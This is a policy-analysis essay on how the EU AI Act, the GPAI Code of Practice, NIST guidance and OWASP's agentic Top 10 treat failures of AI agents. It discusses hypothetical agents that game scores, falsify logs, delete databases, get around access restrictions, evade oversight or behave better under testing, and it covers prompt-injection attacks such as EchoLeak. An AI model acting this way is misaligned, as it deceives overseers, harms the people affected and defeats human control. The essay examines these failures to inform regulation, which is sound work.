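Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information.

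Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer without checking it.

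Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the accuracy level in the instructions. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Cybersecurity means resilience against outsiders who try to change how the system behaves, for instance by corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause mistakes.

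Accidents therefore fall mostly under accuracy and robustness, and compromise falls under cybersecurity. No article mentions misalignment by name. An agent that games its score might violate several of these requirements, but an inspector would have to describe the problem as inaccuracy, poor oversight or bad risk management.

For cybersecurity, Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "do not delete files", is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The limit has to be enforced outside the model. An agent that summarises email should get read-only access to the inbox, so that it cannot send or delete anything. As in the database example, such a limit helps whatever the cause of the failure, which is perhaps why it is their paper's most persuasive recommendation.

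If something does go wrong, the provider may have to report it. Article 3(49) defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

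Under this definition, whether a planted email, a bug or a gamed score is reportable depends only on whether it causes one of these harms. This avoids the question of what the system knew, which caused much trouble for the definitions of Shah and colleagues. But it also means that an agent could lie to its operators for months without causing a serious incident.

### Sorting models by capability

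For general-purpose models, the Act uses the category of *systemic risk*, which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the models' high-impact capabilities. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

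The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risk" for wider social effects. It places loss of control and help with biological weapons in its other two classes, but the EU treats both as systemic risks.

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Some of these concern size and reach, such as the number of parameters and business users. Point (e) concerns performance in evaluations, including the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says these two factors can be decisive. This is about the closest the Act comes to a rule on agents, though the designation applies to the model inside the agent.

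The Act's plainest reference to misalignment is in Recital 110. The recital lists intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties.

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders. These duties fall on the company that makthe model, even if another company builds the agent. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training,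 a threshold few agent builders will come near.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, so most of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and more than a thousand participants from industry, universities and civil society contributed.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

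- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The Code defines loss of control as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This risk stands out because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. It can arise from causes such as misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, power-seeking or resistance to changes in the model's goals.

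This threshold is much lower than that of Bengio and colleagues, since a model presents the risk even if people can usually, but not reliably, shut it down. But the payment agent with the broken stop button might not count, because the definition refers to the model, and the agent's builder could still cut off the agent's access to the model.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. To help with this, an appendix lists *propensities*, meaning tendencies of a model to behave in certain ways:

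- misalignment with human intent;
- misalignment with human values;
- a tendency to use its capabilities harmfully;
- hallucination;
- discriminatory bias;
- unreliable performance;
- lawlessness, or acting without reasonable regard for legal duties and other people's legal interests;
- single-minded pursuit of goals, harmful resistance to having them changed, or power-seeking;
- collusion with other AI systems;
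- poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems.

The Code lists hallucination and power-seeking together, as the International AI Safety Report does in its malfunction class. Unlike the report, the Code names misalignment separately from unreliability, so a signatory can't treat a model that works against its users as merely inaccurate. But these propensities matter only as sources of systemic risk. A model that invents citations doesn't become a matter for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, until the possible harm is very large.

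Signatories have to test models in realistic set-ups, including as agents with tools. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If it isn't, they must restrict the model or hold it back. Gardhouse and colleagues add that signatories must give the authorities a report on each model by its release, though signatories acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer.

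The Code also sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident, and these largely match those for high-risk systems in Article 73 of the Act.

| Event | Model provider (Code) | System provider (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days | No separate deadline |
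| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. Article 73 also sets a two-day limit for a *widespread infringement*, roughly an unlawful practice that harms people in several member states. Under the Code, the provider must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

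Providers must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, and in 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

The legal value of signing the Code is slightly unclear. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, compliance with the Code creates a presumption that the provider has met its duties under the Act. Nannini and colleagues say the same in a table but elsewhere call the Code only an "indicative compliance pathway". The Act's text supports this more cautious description. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a European standard exists, but only compliance with the standard creates the presumption. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

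### A recruitment agent that fails in two ways

Suppose a software firm sells a recruitment agent built on another company's model, whose training compute is above the threshold. A retailer uses the agent to read CVs, rank applicants and send rejections. Annex III lists recruitment, so the agent is high-risk however the firm describes its technology.

At first, the agent misreads dates written in a foreign format, sees career gaps that don't exist, and rejects good applicants because of them. Nobody intended this and the agent hides nothing, so it is an accident.

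Later, the firm starts scoring the agent by the share of rejections for which its log records a full check of the CV. The agent begins rejecting some applicants without opening their files but logs that it checked them, which raises its score. This is specification gaming, and the agent has also falsified the record that people would use to discover it.

| Who has the duty | When the agent misreads dates | When the agent falsifies its log |
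|---|---|---|
| Software firm (system provider) | Manage the risk (Article 9), examine the data for bias (Article 10), achieve and declare suitable accuracy (Article 15), let a recruiter reverse rejections (Article 14) | Ensure that the system records events traceably (Article 12), make effective oversight possible (Article 14), manage the risk of gaming (Article 9) |
| Retailer (deployer) | Assign a competent overseer, monitor the agent and suspend it if it presents a risk (Article 26); explain its role to rejected applicants (Article 86) | The same, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26) |
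| Model company (model provider) | Inform the software firm about the model's capabilities and limits (Article 53) | Test for such tendencies and reduce them where they contribute to systemic risk (Article 55) |

The software firm is mainly responsible for dealing with the misread dates. The model company has little to do, since unfair hiring isn't one of the Code's four named risks. Whether the firm has to report the rejections depends on whom they affect. Applicants with foreign CVs are often foreign nationals, so the error may amount to unlawful discrimination, which would make it a serious incident. If the agent had rejected the same number of good applicants at random, the firm might have nothing to report.

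The software firm is still responsible for the falsified log, and nobody needs to prove that the agent was misaligned or knew what it was doing. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked working agents to find their weaknesses. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider can't rely on an agent's account and must check independently what it did, a standard the firm failed to meet when it let the agent write the log.

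The retailer is in a weaker position. It can keep every log for six months and monitor the agent exactly as the instructions say, and still find nothing wrong, because the records are false.

The model company now has more to do because its training may have caused the behaviour. Nannini and colleagues explain that a model may learn to evade oversight if reinforcement learning has rewarded it for getting past human or automated graders. It may then do so even when its instructions clearly forbid it. Under the Code, the ability to evade oversight is a source of systemic risk, and the company must always assess loss of control before release. But a model that falsely reports having read CVs is much less serious than one that people can't reliably shut down, so the company could record the tendency, judge the systemic risk acceptable and release the model.

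A false log is also not a serious incident in itself. If the applicants whose files the agent never opened were weak candidates, perhaps no one was harmed. Neither company would then have to report the false log, though it may be the more worrying of the two failures.

### Whether the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters the market, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. An agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, all of which can change after the sale.

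Gardhouse and colleagues make the same case against the individual articles. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, but many tasks have none. Their example is an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The recruitment agent is a mixed case, since there is a right way to read a date but no agreed list of the best applicants. Robustness suits agents better because it concerns whether behaviour stays stable when conditions change. But they think the Act treats robustness mainly as protection against technical faults, through backups and fail-safes. This treatment largely leaves out agents that pursue their goals in unintended ways.

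They doubt that human overseers can follow an agent's actions in real time, and they point out that some actions can't be reversed. This seems right, since a recruiter can invite a rejected applicant back, but the rejection has already gone out. Their claim that deployers don't have to implement the oversight measures that providers specify goes a little too far. Article 26 requires deployers to use a system according to its instructions, so a provider can make a measure binding by writing it clearly into those instructions.

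The paper's opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and, in a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The example illustrates how uneven an agent's competence can be. But running such a shop isn't a high-risk use, so even a perfect version of Articles 9, 14 and 15 would not have applied to it.

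Nannini and colleagues think existing law already covers agents in principle, and that building agents that comply is the harder problem. An agent that has *k* tools and takes *n* steps can follow up to *k*^*n* different paths. With 10 tools and 8 steps, that is 100 million paths, far too many to test before release.

Nannini and colleagues are most concerned about *drift*, a gradual change in an agent's behaviour after it enters the market. A provider needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Choosing among documented tools doesn't count if the provider has assessed it in advance, but retraining on new data may. Drift is harder to classify because no single event marks the change. For example, a recruitment agent might remember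 which candidates managers liked and slowly come to favour two universities. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't lawfully go on the EU market if its provider can't trace such drift. The providers of many agents on sale today probably can't.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to the idea of intended purpose itself. An agent generates steps that nobody programmed, so they consider all its intermediate actions inherently unforeseeable. I don't find this convincing, because a provider can foresee that an agent with access to email might send a bad email, even if the provider can't predict which one. Osmond and Jego also criticise the UK's data protection regulator, arguing that an agent is strictly bound by its prompt and tools, which is hard to reconcile with their complaint about the Act.

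They are more persuasive when they criticise the G7 for tying its rules to how advanced a model is. An older model that runs in a loop and can write to a database has a lot of agency, while a leading model that only writes text has none. The same objection applies to the Act's compute threshold.

The clearest gap is that most of the Act doesn't apply to the companies that run an agent's tools, such as databases and online services, because they are neither system providers nor model providers. Article 25 requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but the provider can't sign one in advance with a service that the agent discovers only while it is working. Both *Regulating AI Agents* and *AI Agents Under EU Law* identify this problem, and the Commission's FAQ doesn't address it.

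### What applies in October 2026

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

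The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards were late. Gardhouse and colleagues expected the standards in the last quarter of 2026.

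The Omnibus also changed who enforces the rules. National authorities normally supervise high-risk systems, but the AI Office takes over when the same company makes both the system and the model inside it. In the recruitment example, a national authority would supervise the software firm and the AI Office would supervise the model company. If the model company sold the agent, the AI Office would supervise both the agent and the model.

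It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff. It had about 125 in late 2025, spread over six units. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 for the AI safety unit alone. METR, which works almost entirely on evaluating the risks of advanced agents, employs 30. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues wrote that no authority had yet announced an enforcement action under the Act, although its bans on certain practices had applied for over a year.

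In the recruitment example, the delay means that the Commission can already ask the model company how it tests for deception and power-seeking, but no authority can yet enforce the accuracy requirement against the firm whose agent misreads dates. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant has to rely on older law, such as the rules on discrimination and automated decisions. Even after that date, the Act gives individuals no right to sue, so compensation depends on other legislation, including the Product Liability Directive.

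Some agents may escape the high-risk duties for longer. As passed in 2024, the Act exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless someone later modified them significantly. If that exemption moves with the new dates, a recruitment agent sold this year could stay exempt until it is significantly modified, which may be hard to determine for an agent whose behaviour changes gradually.

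## NIST: from trustworthy characteristics to misaligned objectives

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and "use-case agnostic", so any organisation can apply it to any AI system. It treats an agent that screens CVs the same as one that summarises meetings, whereas the EU AI Act imposes far heavier duties for the first.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists the properties that a trustworthy system should have and groups harms by whether they affect people, organisations or ecosystems. Ecosystems here include the natural environment and interconnected systems such as global finance. The framework doesn't sort risks by cause, so an organisation can use both lists without deciding whether a harm would come from a bug, an attacker or an unwanted goal.

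| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps performing without failure |
| Safe | It doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised access and use, and it withstands unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs |
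| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how it works and what its outputs mean |
| Privacy-enhanced | It helps to safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users deal with harmful bias and discrimination |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other six characteristics of trustworthy AI. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, protecting privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse.

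NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* sets policies and responsibilities and applies across the other three. *Map* establishes the context and identifies risks, *Measure* assesses them, and *Manage* deals with them in order of priority.

### Recording a mistake and a wrong aim

Two of the database deletions, the honest mistake and the gamed score, show what this means for agents. A company that followed the framework would probably record them like this:

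| Part of the framework | The agent mistakes the database | The agent games its score |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | To the organisation | To the organisation |
| Characteristics | Valid and reliable; safe | The same, plus accountable and transparent, because the summary is false |
| Map | The agent can delete live data | The agent can delete live data |
| Measure | How often it deletes the wrong records | The number of unresolved errors, which is the score it gamed |
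| Manage | Restrict its permissions and keep a backup | The same, and replace the score |

The two records are nearly identical. Only the Measure row points to a wrong aim, and the company could easily miss it there because an agent that empties the database gets a perfect result. NIST warns that measurement approaches can be oversimplified or gamed, but the warning is about how organisations develop metrics and doesn't mention that the system itself might game them.

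NIST also uses the word "align" differently from most AI safety researchers. It writes that responsible practices can help align decisions about a system's design and use with intended aims and values. NIST is referring here to the organisation's decisions and doesn't mention the system's own goals.

### The twelve risks of generative AI

In July 2024 NIST added a *profile*, which applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. A footnote gives "one possible way" to group them, using the familiar classes of malfunction, misuse and systemic risk. NIST took this grouping partly from the interim International AI Safety Report.

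| Risk | What it covers | Group in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice to commit self-harm or crimes | Malfunction |
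| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | All three |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions | Systemic |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, and outputs that are too uniform | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system or emotional entanglement with it | Misuse |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale | Misuse |
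| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets | Systemic |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse material and fake intimate images | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data, models and software that nobody has properly vetted | Malfunction |

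Some of these placements are odd. Human-AI configuration fits badly under misuse, because someone who trusts a chatbot too much intends no harm. Information security covers both attacks that use an AI system, such as a criminal writing malicious software with it, and attacks on one, such as corrupting its training data or planting instructions in something it reads. The email that hijacked the database agent therefore falls under the same risk as AI-assisted hacking.

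None of the twelve risks is misalignment. Harmful bias comes closest, at least under Shah and colleagues' broad definition. Confabulation would only partly cover the agent's false summary. NIST explains confabulation as a natural result of how models predict likely text, but this agent reported a repair because doing so was associated with a better score.

NIST includes deception in its descriptions of the risks, but not as something a system does in pursuit of a goal. Confabulated content may deceive users, and a model might falsely claim to be human. NIST attributes an explicit intent to deceive only to the people who spread disinformation.

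According to Anthropic (2026), which commented on NIST's work on agents, the April 2024 draft included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive or obfuscating behaviour by AI systems under the risk of human-AI configuration. The final version limits that risk to how people relate to a system, for instance by treating it as human or by trusting it too much or too little.

NIST may have made the cut because the final profile covers only risks for which evidence already existed, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The draft had cited research on deceptive models, so NIST may have thought that evidence too thin, though I found no statement of its reasons. The omission would be hard to defend under the same rule today, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have since found specification gaming in every frontier model they tested.

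### Misalignment as a security risk

Misaligned objectives returned to NIST's work in January 2026, this time as a security problem, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. MeriTalk describes the request as part of the administration's push to move NIST from evaluating existential risk towards security practices and measurement, so it is a little surprising that the request names misalignment when the 2024 profile does not.

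The request sets aside risks that agents share with other software, such as a faulty login system. It concentrates on three that come from the machine learning model inside the agent:

- attacks through hostile data, either during training or when the agent reads something an attacker has planted;
- models in which someone has deliberately placed a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off;
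- uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example through specification gaming or the pursuit of "misaligned objectives".

NIST's announcement of the request, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, moves poisoned training data from the first group of risks to the second, which it calls insecure models. It leaves the third risk unchanged, describing it as harm to security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

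Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three standard goals of information security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and availability means that people can use it when they need it. An agent that wipes a database to improve its score damages both integrity and availability.

Under the request, a security failure no longer requires an intruder. The 2023 AI RMF describes a secure system as one that protects these three goals by preventing *unauthorised* access and use. The database agent had valid credentials and permission to delete, so its gaming was hardly a security failure by that definition.

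Treating misalignment as a security risk has practical advantages. An investigator can check whether data are missing or false without establishing what the agent knew. Security engineers are used to limiting the damage from people and programs they don't fully trust. In its request, NIST mentions two of their usual principles, *least privilege*, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs, and *zero trust*, which means trusting no part by default. NIST also asks how well people can undo an agent's actions.

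The approach misses harms that leave data and systems intact. In the recruitment example, the agent that misread foreign dates rejected good applicants but arguably breached none of the three goals. The agent that logged checks it had never made did breach integrity, because its records were false. The result would likely be the opposite under the EU AI Act, where the rejections could be a serious incident but the false log alone could not.

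Misuse is also largely outside the request. NIST asks respondents not to comment on people's use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, unless it bears directly on the security of the agents themselves. NIST has a separate draft, AI 800-1, on managing the misuse of powerful models. The division makes sense, but the employee with a grudge is hard to classify under it, because he didn't plant hostile data or a backdoor, and the agent that deleted the database for him was working properly.

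### What the respondents said

CAISI accepted comments until 9 March 2026. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

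*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), an independent round-up for the Technology Policy Institute, counts over 80 substantive comments. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft asked for agent-specific profiles, or for *overlays*, which adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system.

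The comments focused mostly on attackers. Wallsten and Oh Lam call indirect prompt injection, the planted-email attack, the consensus top threat. Some filings cited research in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past them more than 90% of the time. Several commenters therefore wanted at least one safeguard outside the model, in ordinary software that enforces a rule the same way every time. Such a rule would also stop a misaligned agent, but that wasn't the main reason for proposing it. None of the round-up's ten main takeaways is specifically about misaligned objectives.

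The comment from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit that major AI developers support, has the same emphasis. The forum's first concern is "rogue action", which it defines as unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour. This definition could cover misalignment, but the only driver the forum names is prompt injection, so the concern is mainly about hijacked agents. Its other three concerns are leaks of sensitive data, attacks on a model's integrity and unsafe configuration.

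Two comments dealt with the third risk directly, and they interpreted it differently.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that unreliability alone can make an agent a security threat, even if the agent is not misaligned. Its researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They ran each task five times to see whether an agent behaved consistently under the same conditions. They also reworded instructions, introduced faults such as timeouts, and compared each agent's stated confidence with its results.

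Agents often handled the timeouts well but failed when someone rephrased the instruction. Most couldn't predict which tasks they would get wrong. Accuracy rose steadily from the models of early 2024 to those of late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways to approach a task. These models are now about a year old or older, so the scores are less useful than the method.

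The researchers' example is an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. They call this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces the airline's policy inconsistently. Their reading fits the request, which covers any behaviour of an uncompromised model that threatens the three goals, though it seems to stretch the word "security". The third risk therefore includes both random errors and misaligned objectives, much like the malfunction class of the International AI Safety Report.

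Anthropic's comment concerns agents that stay within their permissions, aren't under attack and still do something their users never meant to authorise. It gives three examples:

- A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either.
- An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
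- An agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information.

Anthropic argues that NIST's security documents have no category for such cases because they assume the danger is an outside attacker or a person who misuses the system. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning leaves out failures that come from design flaws, and AI 800-1 leaves out accidents. All seven examples of an incident in NIST's guide to incident response begin with "an attacker". The guide also defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", but an agent that uses the calendar access its user gave it arguably has that authority. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft made the same complaint about the definition.

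The gap is real but somewhat narrower than Anthropic suggests. The AI RMF already covers a wrongly deleted inbox as a failure of reliability, so the main thing missing is a category in the security documents. The three examples also differ more than the comment implies. In the first, the agent simply misunderstands an ambiguous request. In the other two, it gets around a restriction, which is much closer to misalignment. Anthropic says that "nothing malfunctioned" in all three. A customer who lost a year of emails might well call that a defect, and Anthropic has some interest in describing it otherwise because it sells agents.

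The salary example also shows a limit of the request. The agent had permission to read every document it used, so according to Anthropic, it did not technically breach confidentiality. If that is right, one of the clearest cases of an agent defeating a rule's purpose may fall outside NIST's new category.

### Standards and revisions still under way

In February 2026 CAISI launched NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a programme to help industry develop technical standards for agents. Its three parts are support for industry-led standards, work on open protocols that let agents from different companies operate together, and research into agent identity and security testing. Its first activities were consultations. Besides the request, NIST sought comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation and planned listening sessions for particular sectors.

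The main published result so far seems to be the summary of responses. In June, Wallsten and Oh Lam still described NIST as developing agent security guidance.

The work on identity would help more against impostors than against agents with misaligned objectives. If every agent has its own verifiable credentials, a company can detect impostors, trace an action to the agent that took it, and quickly withdraw that agent's access. But an agent that games its score has genuine credentials, so checking them would not reveal its aims.

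NIST is also revising the AI RMF itself, according to the project's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The page listed no second version in mid-2026, although some vendors have claimed that one exists. In April NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

The known instructions for the revision have little to do with agents and would not add a question about a system's goals. NIST notes in its online edition that the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

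### The case for leaving causes out

A framework that ignores causes has advantages. A hospital, a bank and a small software firm can all use the same seven characteristics, for a loan model as well as for an agent. NIST wrote them before agents were common, and they still apply. A company can also restrict an agent's permissions without waiting for researchers to agree on what misalignment is.

NIST also writes that where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. This condition doesn't depend on the cause, so a misaligned agent with access to a power grid could meet it without anyone first proving that the agent was misaligned.

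However, an organisation can follow every step of NIST's framework without asking whether the agent's aims are right. NIST defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific use. If the company with the database has written its requirement as "fewer unresolved errors", the agent that deletes everything passes validation. The framework allows a team to ask whether the requirement matches what the company wants, but a busy team could easily skip that question. NIST also lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so a team that never considered the agent's aims could approve the agent in good faith.

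NIST's guidance on testing has a similar weakness. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use. This is good advice for any system, but NIST attributes the difference to the setting. A team following this advice might make its tests more realistic without considering that an agent could recognise a test and behave better during it.

I think the objection is correct, but NIST could address it and still keep a framework that works for everyone. A profile for agents could include questions about what the agent's score rewards, whether the agent has tried to get around a restriction, and whether its reports match an independent record. The 2024 draft already allowed for such questions, as does the third risk in the 2026 request.

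The wording of NIST's guidance matters even though the guidance is voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and to be included in government contracts and insurance terms. If that happens while the guidance has no question about an agent's aims, a company that never tested its agent for specification gaming could still show that it had followed accepted practice.

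## Agentic security guidance: attacked, mistaken and rogue agents

The OWASP GenAI Security Project included misalignment in its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of security risks published in December 2025, a month before NIST asked about misaligned objectives. More than 100 experts contributed to the list, which begins with hijacked goals and ends with rogue agents. Auth0, which sells login software, says the risks are ranked from most to least critical. Each entry's number begins with ASI, which stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, not artificial superintelligence.

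### Ten risks, with and without an attacker

The list mixes attacks with faults. Five of the ten entries make little sense without an attacker, while the other five describe failures that can also happen without one.

| Entry | What happens | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions replace the agent's goal | Yes |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party agent, tool or prompt template brings in something harmful | Usually |
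| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Crafted text leads the agent to run unsafe code | Yes |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted content in the agent's memory changes what it does later | Yes |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Fake messages misdirect a group of agents | Yes |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way | No |
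| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more access than it should have | No |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads from agent to agent and grows | No |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | No, though some summaries assume one |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent acts against its purpose and may conceal it | No, though some summaries assume one |

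Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who led the work, connect several entries to known attacks in their launch post, also called *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Their example for ASI01 is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned AI assistants into tools for quietly stealing data.

Summaries of some entries differ in whether they mention an attacker. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes ASI09 as attackers exploiting people's trust through deception or emotional manipulation. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write only that confident, polished explanations misled operators into approving harmful actions, which can also happen when an agent is simply wrong but sounds confident.

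Three of the four database deletions fit the list fairly well. The one involving the planted email is goal hijack, the one involving the misreading is tool misuse, and the one involving the gamed score and false summary belongs under rogue agents. The case of the employee with the grudge is harder to place because the agent's instructions, tools and credentials were all in order, but tool misuse is probably the closest category.

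### Cascades and rogue agents

OWASP defines Cascading Failures (ASI08) by how harm spreads. Fainstein's *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection* gives the formal definition as a single fault that passes between autonomous agents and grows into system-wide harm. The fault may be a hallucination, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory. Because the category covers both attacks, such as malicious inputs, and faults that need no attacker, such as hallucinations, an investigator who files an incident under ASI08 still has to find out how it began.

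One mechanism Fainstein describes is a feedback loop, in which two agents' outputs become each other's inputs. For example, one agent might forecast demand from recent orders while another places orders based on the forecast. A single invented figure then produces real orders, which the first agent treats as evidence that the figure was right. The loop works the same way if a competitor planted the figure.

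Summaries disagree more about Rogue Agents (ASI10). Palo Alto Networks calls them "compromised or malicious" agents, while TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes them as compromised or misaligned. An investigator using Palo Alto Networks' description would look for an intruder and, on finding none, might conclude that the agent had merely made a mistake.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe ASI10 as misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. They don't mention compromise, and their example is the Replit deletion, in which a coding agent wiped a database without any intruder. Since they led the project, their account deserves more weight than a vendor's. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, another vendor summary, includes both an agent that sends data out after a prompt injection and a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups, which is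 clearly specification gaming. On the most natural reading, compromise is one way an agent can go rogue, but not the only way.

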